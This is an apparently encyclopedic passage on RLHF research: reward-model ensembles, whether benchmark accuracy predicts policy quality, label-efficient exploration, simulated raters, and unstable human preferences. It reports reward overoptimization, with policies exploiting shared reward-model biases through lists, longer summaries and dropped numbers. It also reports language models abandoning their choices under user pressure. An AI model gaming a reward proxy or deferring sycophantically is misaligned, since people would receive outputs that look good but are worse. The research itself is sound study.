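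For best-of-n with n up to 12,500, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement eliminated overoptimization. With flipped labels, the final gold score was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. The plain average did not prevent overoptimization with flipped labels, because one badly inflated score can still raise the average. For PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

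Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences and were less optimistic. At each of three sizes, they pretrained Google's T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, which means they shared more of their errors.

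Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to judge outputs after reinforcement learning, they found more overoptimization, so the first judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

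No ensemble stopped the policies from exploiting biases shared by all its members. Assistants trained for helpfulness began to write about half their answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data, preferred or rejected, were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. News summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

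*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, its average score converges, and so does the policy trained on that score. If the members' errors are independent, they cancel out, and the policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the members share, so in that case the policy approaches the one that is best under the biased score.

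### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, and public benchmarks rank reward models the same way. RewardBench was the first of these benchmarks to be widely used. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a problem with this method, because their reward models ranked answers differently even though they were almost equally accurate.

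Three papers from 2024 compared reward models' accuracy with the results of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but that reward models of about equal accuracy could produce considerably different policies. Accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

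*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Most of the prompts were unpublished requests from real users. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model will do in best-of-n.

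The link was much weaker in PPO training with 17 of the reward models. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all gave about equally good ones, except that those that did not match the policy's training could do badly despite top scores. Results dropped most when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even when both of those descended from the same pretrained Llama model. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any decline later in training.

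The contrast was sharper in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used each to train the same 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

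Lai and colleagues think the difference came from the models' reasons for their choices. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but only because the reply used bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave a wrong or superficial reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

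Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.38, with the quality of the trained policy. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound raised the correlation above 0.92. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from a handful of reward models, including some that the researchers had trained to give sound reasons, and because Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores are more closely linked to the results of both best-of-n and PPO than those of earlier benchmarks.

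### How a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Best-of-n also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well. In the simplest case, with no KL penalty and no similarity between answers, training changes the logarithm of an answer's weight at the rate

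probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

and the weights, divided by their sum, give the new probabilities. An answer gains weight quickly only if the policy already writes it fairly often and its score is well above average.

The three answers in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The best answer's rate is 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26. Another reward model might score the same answers 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and give a 2 only to a still better answer that the policy writes once in a million tries. This model ranks all four answers correctly, but the rate for the best of the three common answers is only 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.007) = 0.0026, a hundred times slower. The rate for the rare answer is slower still.

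Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Improvement is slow when the scores vary little across the answers that the policy is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

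They tested this by training a 2.8B policy with reward models that differed in accuracy and variance. A gold reward model supplied the labels. The table shows three of the reward models and the gold model.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a public dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
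| Gold ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs as the gold model did, but with compressed scores, raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model worked better than the gold model. With longer training, the gold scores of policies trained on imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could fall. The variance of the reward scores thus affects how fast a policy improves, and the reward model's accuracy affects how much the policy can improve before overoptimization sets in.

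The table also shows why benchmark accuracy can be misleading. The reward model trained on the dataset's answers is 13 points more accurate on those answers than the one trained on the policy's answers, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's answers. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

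Some reward model errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the excellent answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so the average reward is about −0.82. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.002 for the excellent one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. By then the excellent answer is only 0.2 above average and still very rare, so progress nearly stops. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a score of −1 would prevent this.

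Other mistakes make almost no difference. If a reward model overrates a bad answer but still scores it below the policy's average, the policy will usually still learn to write it less often. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of accuracy that ignores such errors. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure better predicted the gain in gold score. Theirs usually predicted it better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain was still below 0.4, and was negative for some models and datasets.

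For now, a benchmark score is not a reliable way to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model.

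## Google DeepMind's experiment on saving labels, 2026

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to train a language model as well as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000. They projected that the saving would reach 1,000-fold at a million labels. This is a much larger claim than the one Christiano and colleagues made in 2017 for games and simulated robots. However, all the labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model much larger than the one being trained, rather than from people.

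### Four ways to use the same labels

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took 202,000 prompts from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, science and other subjects. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test. For each training prompt, the simulated rater compared one pair of answers. It scored both, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability of choosing each answer, and picked one at random according to those probabilities. Unlike the gold reward model of 2022, it therefore sometimes chose the answer with the lower score.

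| Procedure | Policy that writes the answers | Pair that the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting policy | two random answers |
| Periodic | a new policy after every 25,600 labels | two random answers |
| Online | a policy updated after every 64 labels | two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | a policy updated after every 64 labels | the most informative pair out of 16 answers |

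The periodic procedure resembles Anthropic's weekly rounds of 2022. It retrains the models from scratch each round, which takes a lot of compute if the rounds are short. The online procedures avoid this by adjusting the existing models a little after each batch.

### Choosing the most informative pair

The information-directed procedure looks for pairs about which the reward model is unsure. It does this in five steps.

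1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. The main part of the reward model processes each answer and passes its internal representation to 100 small networks, called heads. Each head gives the answer its own score.
3. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula turns each head's two scores into a probability that the rater will prefer the first answer. This gives 100 estimates of the same probability.
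4. The software selects the pair whose estimates have the largest variance, and the simulated rater judges only that pair.
5. The new label trains the main reward model and each of the heads.

The heads start with different random weights, and each contains a random part that training never changes. These random differences keep the heads' estimates for a comparison far apart until training on many relevant labels brings them together. The heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

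The variance across heads distinguishes pairs the model hasn't learned to predict from pairs on which raters would split evenly. Suppose half of the 100 heads predict a probability of 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so a label would indicate which half is closer to the truth. If all 100 heads predict 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The model already predicts an even split among raters, so one more label would change it very little.

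One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tanked", with the win rate falling sharply. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. They prevented it by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that trains the policy:

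signal for answer A = P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write A, and a negative one less likely. The procedure uses each pair in both orders, so B gets a signal too. If the reward model estimates a 0.7 chance that A is preferred, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2 without the nudge. With a nudge of ε = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

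This probably helps because lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of something else, possibly text that the policy has never produced and the reward model has never scored. The nudge puts more weight on reinforcing answers that the policy does produce.

The researchers also used an unusual KL penalty, which penalized drift from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters instead of from the frozen starting policy. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point, so it protects less against overoptimization than the standard penalty.

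### Tenfold measured, thousandfold projected

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and the information-directed procedure did best. Its tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, but the choice of pairs was not the only difference between the two. The information-directed procedure also had fresh answers, the nudge, and policy updates that concentrated on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers. Comparing it with the online procedure better measures what active choice adds, because those two are otherwise very similar.

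The thousandfold saving is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each procedure:

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The numbers a and b are fitted separately for each procedure, and b sets how quickly losses become rarer. With two such curves, the saving grows as a power of n that depends on the ratio of their b values. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many as the researchers used.

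The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%. That can't happen if the starting policy already gives the best possible answer to some prompts, such as the one-word question about sentiment. If the two policies tie on a tenth of the prompts, the win rate can't exceed 95%. The real saving would be larger than projected if the offline curve flattens sooner than the formula assumes, and smaller if the information-directed curve does.

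Asghari and colleagues state that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. They developed all four procedures by trial and error, so how well offline RLHF did depends partly on how much they tuned it.

### Diminishing returns to more labels

An earlier paper, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), had suggested that more data would not help RLHF much. Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9 to 200 billion parameters. The policies improved quickly at first, but further training data brought only marginal gains, even though the reward kept rising. In one typical run, the average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 50.7 to 52.3. More data improved the reward models, and new prompts helped more than extra answers to the same prompts. Much of the reward models' data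 recorded whether answers in mathematics and code were correct, so the experiment was only partly about preferences.

More prompts can hurt the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

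Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit.

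The limit from K is the same square-root formula that fits the pattern Anthropic saw in 2022. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than give the best relevant answer among those compared. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which grows very slowly with N because each new record is harder to beat. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels.

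In simplified form, the gain grows as √min(log M, K). The table shows what this means when K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons (M) | log M | Gain relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 9.9 | 1.24 |
| 200,000 | 12.2 | 1.38 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1.47 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1.80 |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40%. When the gain grows this slowly, a small improvement in quality looks like a huge saving in labels. If offline RLHF followed this law, using 200,000 labels instead of 20,000 would raise its gain by 11%, and using a billion instead of a million would raise it by 22%. A method could therefore match offline RLHF with a thousandth of the labels if it got about a fifth more reward from any given set of labels. This makes Google DeepMind's savings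 much less surprising, though they would still matter to anyone paying for labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They optimized against each proxy and recorded the highest gold score reached. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain. Growth in proportion to M explained 57%, and growth in proportion to √M explained 80%, so the test clearly rules out both. It hardly distinguishes √log M from plain log M, which explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two forms differ most at very large values of M, for which nobody has data.

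They also selected or reweighted answers already drawn from a fixed model instead of training policies. They found each peak using gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

Asghari and colleagues' results are consistent with the law, because its proof assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. The information-directed procedure uses earlier labels to choose each pair, and the answers come from a policy that those labels have already improved. For example, finding the best of 1,000 answers with certainty, using error-free comparisons all chosen in advance, requires comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons. A knockout tournament, in which each round depends on the last, needs 999. The practical saving is smaller, because finding an answer close to the best takes far fewer than 499,500 comparisons even with pairs chosen in advance.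 Aouad and colleagues list adaptive collection, human preferences and policy training as future work.

### Mixed results from choosing pairs

Other experiments have found much less benefit from active choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random choice while training models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh answers. The active method kept the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It gave no reliable gain in win rate over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long.

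Active choice did help when training was fragile. With a 2B Gemma model trained to be harmless, random choice sometimes led to a collapse. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, but hardly changed with active choice. Oh and colleagues also saw policies trained on a weak judge's labels win more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while losing over 10 points on benchmarks. Google DeepMind's evidence consists of win rates and a few sample answers, which would not reveal such a loss.

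The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because Oh and colleagues tested one selection method, which had neither a separate reward model nor a group of heads to show where its predictions were uncertain. Asghari and colleagues also got poor results when they trained without a reward model.

Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. The Bradley–Terry model partly supports this. If the chance of preferring A is p, the information one label gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when p is 95%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found the opposite in practice. Several earlier methods found good answers but chose pairs that were too similar in quality, and the resulting data was worse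 than data from random pairs. Methods that looked for a clear difference in quality did better.

The two results concern different goals. A near-tie helps measure a small difference precisely, but a policy learns more from comparing a good answer with a bad one. Variance among the heads doesn't inherently favor either kind of pair, since their estimates may vary whether the difference is large or small.

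Even a sensible rule for seeking out uncertainty can waste labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyzed methods that favor answers whose rewards might turn out to be high. In their example, answer A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. The first two draws miss A with probability 4/9. If they do, the method favors B and C because how they compare with A is still uncertain. But it draws both answers from the same updated policy, so it keeps comparing B with C and gets no information about A. With probability at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to the KL penalty β. Li and Yan instead draw one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy. They proved that this avoids the exponential delay, though only for a simplified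 problem with a single prompt.

### Starting from a few hundred labels

A developer with only a few hundred labels can also use them to train a classifier that labels more data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 human labels to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on those pairs. The probe predicted people's choices in Anthropic's dialogue data only 57% to 62% of the time, but that is close to the rate at which raters and researchers had agreed.

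For four of the five models, the resulting policy beat one trained with DPO directly on the same 500 labels. With the largest, a 14B model, it won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels to match it, so using the probe was about as good as having two to five times as many labels. A language model judged nearly all of these comparisons, but four people checked 250 pairs and found the same general pattern.

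In a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, a pretrained model's activations separated preferred answers from rejected ones, but the separation shrank or vanished in the version trained to be an assistant. An assistant model used to simulate raters may therefore be a poor substitute for people whose tastes differ from those it was trained on.

### What simulated raters leave out

In Google DeepMind's experiment, the same simulated rater supplied the labels and computed the win rates. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly a method learns one fixed set of preferences. It can't show whether people would like the result, because learning the rater's mistakes also raises the policy's win rate. Asghari and colleagues argue that their rater is a demanding stand-in for people because it is much larger than the policy and learned from real human feedback. But its choices exactly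 follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward models also assume.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked this kind of setup against people. They made 13 simulated raters by prompting OpenAI models in different ways. These agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. They then ranked 11 systems using simulated raters throughout and again using people, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.98. If this carries over to Google DeepMind's experiment, its ranking of the four procedures is probably right.

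Simulated raters were much less accurate at measuring the size of an improvement. PPO training on their labels raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 37% to 47% when the simulated raters judged. When people judged, the win rate went from 44% to 43%, while PPO training on human labels raised it to 55%. An experiment that used simulated raters for both training and testing would have reported a ten-point gain that people did not find.

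Label noise also affected the results. Dubois and colleagues had flipped a quarter of their simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. With those labels, as with human ones, heavy optimization eventually made the policy worse. With a single, consistent GPT-4 rater, overoptimization disappeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to what people thought. GPT-4's labels still produced a better policy than the noisy ones, winning 50% of human comparisons. A consistent rater may therefore be better for training a product, although one that imitates people realistically is useful for studying a method.

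Simulated raters are even less reliable for individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four models and rank them, and had GPT-4o play each person in a parallel experiment. GPT-4o's average scores for the models had a correlation of at least 0.98 with people's, though four models are too few for a demanding test. GPT-4o picked a person's favorite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. A person's own ratings and ranking agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

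GPT-4o also ranked the first model it saw as the best in 45% of its own trials and the last model it saw as the best in 7%, while people only slightly preferred the last. It flattered the models more than people did and avoided subjects such as abortion and immigration. Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulators now exist. Google DeepMind's rater avoids some of these faults, since it scores each answer separately and doesn't write the prompts. But it represents one average taste, so it can't show how many labels RLHF would need when raters want different things.

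Random noise doesn't reproduce human inconsistency either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that people's inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. Such errors don't cancel out as labels accumulate. Active choice could make this worse if the pairs the heads disagree on also confuse people.

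Collecting labels online also brings back the problem that led OpenAI to switch to batches after 2019. Updating the reward model after every 64 labels means more than 300 updates over 20,000 labels, and a poor rater's labels could affect any of them.

A test with people would not be too expensive to run. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons of answers to fairly simple prompts. At that rate, the labels for two runs, one with 20,000 and the other with 200,000, would cost about $66,000.

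## Raters who did not notice that their choices had been swapped, 2026

RLHF treats a rater's choice as evidence of a stable preference, so that the same person would usually choose the same way again. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu challenged this assumption by secretly switching raters' choices and asking them to explain what they had supposedly chosen, and almost none of them objected. This is weaker evidence against training labels than it first appears, but when other researchers asked people to choose again three days later, about a third of the choices changed.

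### Explaining an answer they had rejected

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed each of them 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data. For half the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness." They first reported it in 2005 in a study using photographs of faces, where participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

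Wu's participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand. Forty-two explanations matched the answer on the page, 69 matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify. So when people missed a swap and gave a specific reason, it more often fit their original choice. The people who gave such reasons seem to have remembered something about why they chose that answer.

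### Noticing without saying so

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the page showed the wrong answer, so some people may have noticed and kept quiet. Nine participants who never objected later described the swaps in a questionnaire.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility with 41 people who chose between color photographs. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers revealed the swapping, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Most of those who had reported nothing said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

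In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, participants could later pick out only 29% of the unreported swaps. Some people evidently miss swaps, especially when the options are hard to tell apart. Two chatbot answers to the same question may be more like two faces than two color photographs, so raters who noticed a swap but didn't report it probably account for only part of Wu's 91%.

Wu argues that for RLHF it doesn't matter whether a rater missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing, because both leave the same bad label. But nobody swaps answers in ordinary labeling, and Wu's software stored each participant's real choice before showing the wrong one. A rater's silence would leave a bad label only if a platform recorded the wrong choice and relied on the rater to catch it.

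People who miss a swap may also have had a real preference when they first chose. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, asked 32 people in Singapore which of two faces was more attractive, and participants objected to only 17% of the swaps. When they rated the faces later in the same session, the swaps had roughly halved the rating advantage of the face they had really chosen, from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.38. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the advantage was 0.55 for swapped pairs and 0.54 for pairs they had chosen between without explaining their choice. The swaps had changed their opinions only briefly, and they still preferred the faces they had originally chosen.

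### The same test on language models

Wu gave a similar test to 15 language models, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and Wu then replied as if it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted the swap no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over people because they could still read their own explanations. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the swap.

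Open pressure worked much better. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but recommended the other answer, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error affected the other two. An LLM judge that supplies training labels normally reads each pair once, and nobody argues with it afterwards. The test therefore measures how easily models defer to people more than whether their labels are stable.

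### Asking again

Repeating the question tests stability more directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked ten people to judge some pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, 59% is not clearly different from guessing, and the researchers left the slight preferences out of their later tests.

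As with agreement between raters, two very different patterns could produce the overall figure of 68%, ties aside. Every rater might lean toward one answer in each pair and choose it 80% of the time, or raters might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Every pair would contain some information about what people want in the first case, but nearly two-thirds would contain none in the second.

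The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that choices vary, so variable choices are not a problem in themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. They also think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Pooling raters' choices can give a stable result even when individual choices vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half, with a reliability of about 0.97. This shows only that another sample of similar raters would give similar results, which would also have been true of the 2019 raters who rewarded copied sentences.

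### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues ask which labels reflect any preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

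They divide responses into four kinds and propose four tests of consistency: asking the same question later, asking it in different words, reversing the order of the options, and asking related questions that depend on the same value. A rater whose response changes over time may have no opinion, while one whose response changes with the wording probably formed an opinion on the spot.

To find examples, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset described by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 on a slider. The search found 44 cases in which a person gave identical answers from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points.

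| Kind of response | What produces it | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no opinion, but the task requires an answer | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | an opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | a misread answer or misunderstood scale | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
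| Genuine preference | a real view, though not yet a settled one | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

The counts don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores and classified them by their own judgment. The cases came from a set of 683 near-identical pairs, and the two scores differed by less than 15 points in 80% of them.

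PRISM's slider scores also exaggerate the problem for RLHF. Participants scored up to four answers at once, so the score for a greeting could depend on the answers shown beside it. RLHF also usually trains on which answer a person prefers, and someone who scores everything higher on one day than on another may still prefer the same answer both times.

### Harm ratings

Wording visibly affected ratings of harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts equivalent. About 71% of the paired ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other words.

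Removing inconsistent raters may have reversed fewer than the reported 18.6% of majority verdicts. Dropping the less consistent half of the raters would move the overall mean rating by only about 6.6 points, because the reported 13 points is the gap between that half and the more consistent half.

They simulated each verdict as a majority vote by five raters. Using only the more consistent raters reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent raters reversed 11. The total, 28 or 18.7%, may be the source of the headline figure. PluriHarms also deliberately includes many borderline prompts, on which a small shift in ratings can reverse a majority.

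The measure of inconsistency is doubtful. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who sensibly gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for a method of self-harm gets a higher inconsistency score for doing so. Someone who gives both prompts 90 looks more consistent and stricter, which could partly explain why consistent raters judged the prompts more harmful.

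Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would lead to better reward models.

### What unstable labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu estimated how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu reversed the labels on a random share of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's data, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on unaltered comparisons. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average margin by which the smaller model scored the preferred answer above the other. Halving the larger model's margin took 33%, and accuracy changed much less than the margin did.

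The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose raters prefer A with probability p, and a share s of the labels is then reversed. The share of labels favoring A becomes

p′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

If s is below 1/2, p′ stays on the same side of 1/2 as p, so a model with enough data still ranks the two answers correctly. But the gap between their scores, log(p′/(1 − p′)), shrinks. The table shows how much it shrinks for p = 0.9, next to the accuracy that Wu's smaller model actually lost.

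| Labels reversed | Labels favoring A | Score gap | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

By this calculation, the gap halves at about 19% for this pair and at no more than 25% for any pair. The larger model's 33% exceeds that limit, so something else about its training must also have affected its scores.

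Smaller score gaps alone do not affect best-of-n, and in reinforcement learning a developer can offset halved scores by halving β, the weight of the KL penalty. Changes in how answers are ranked are more serious. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

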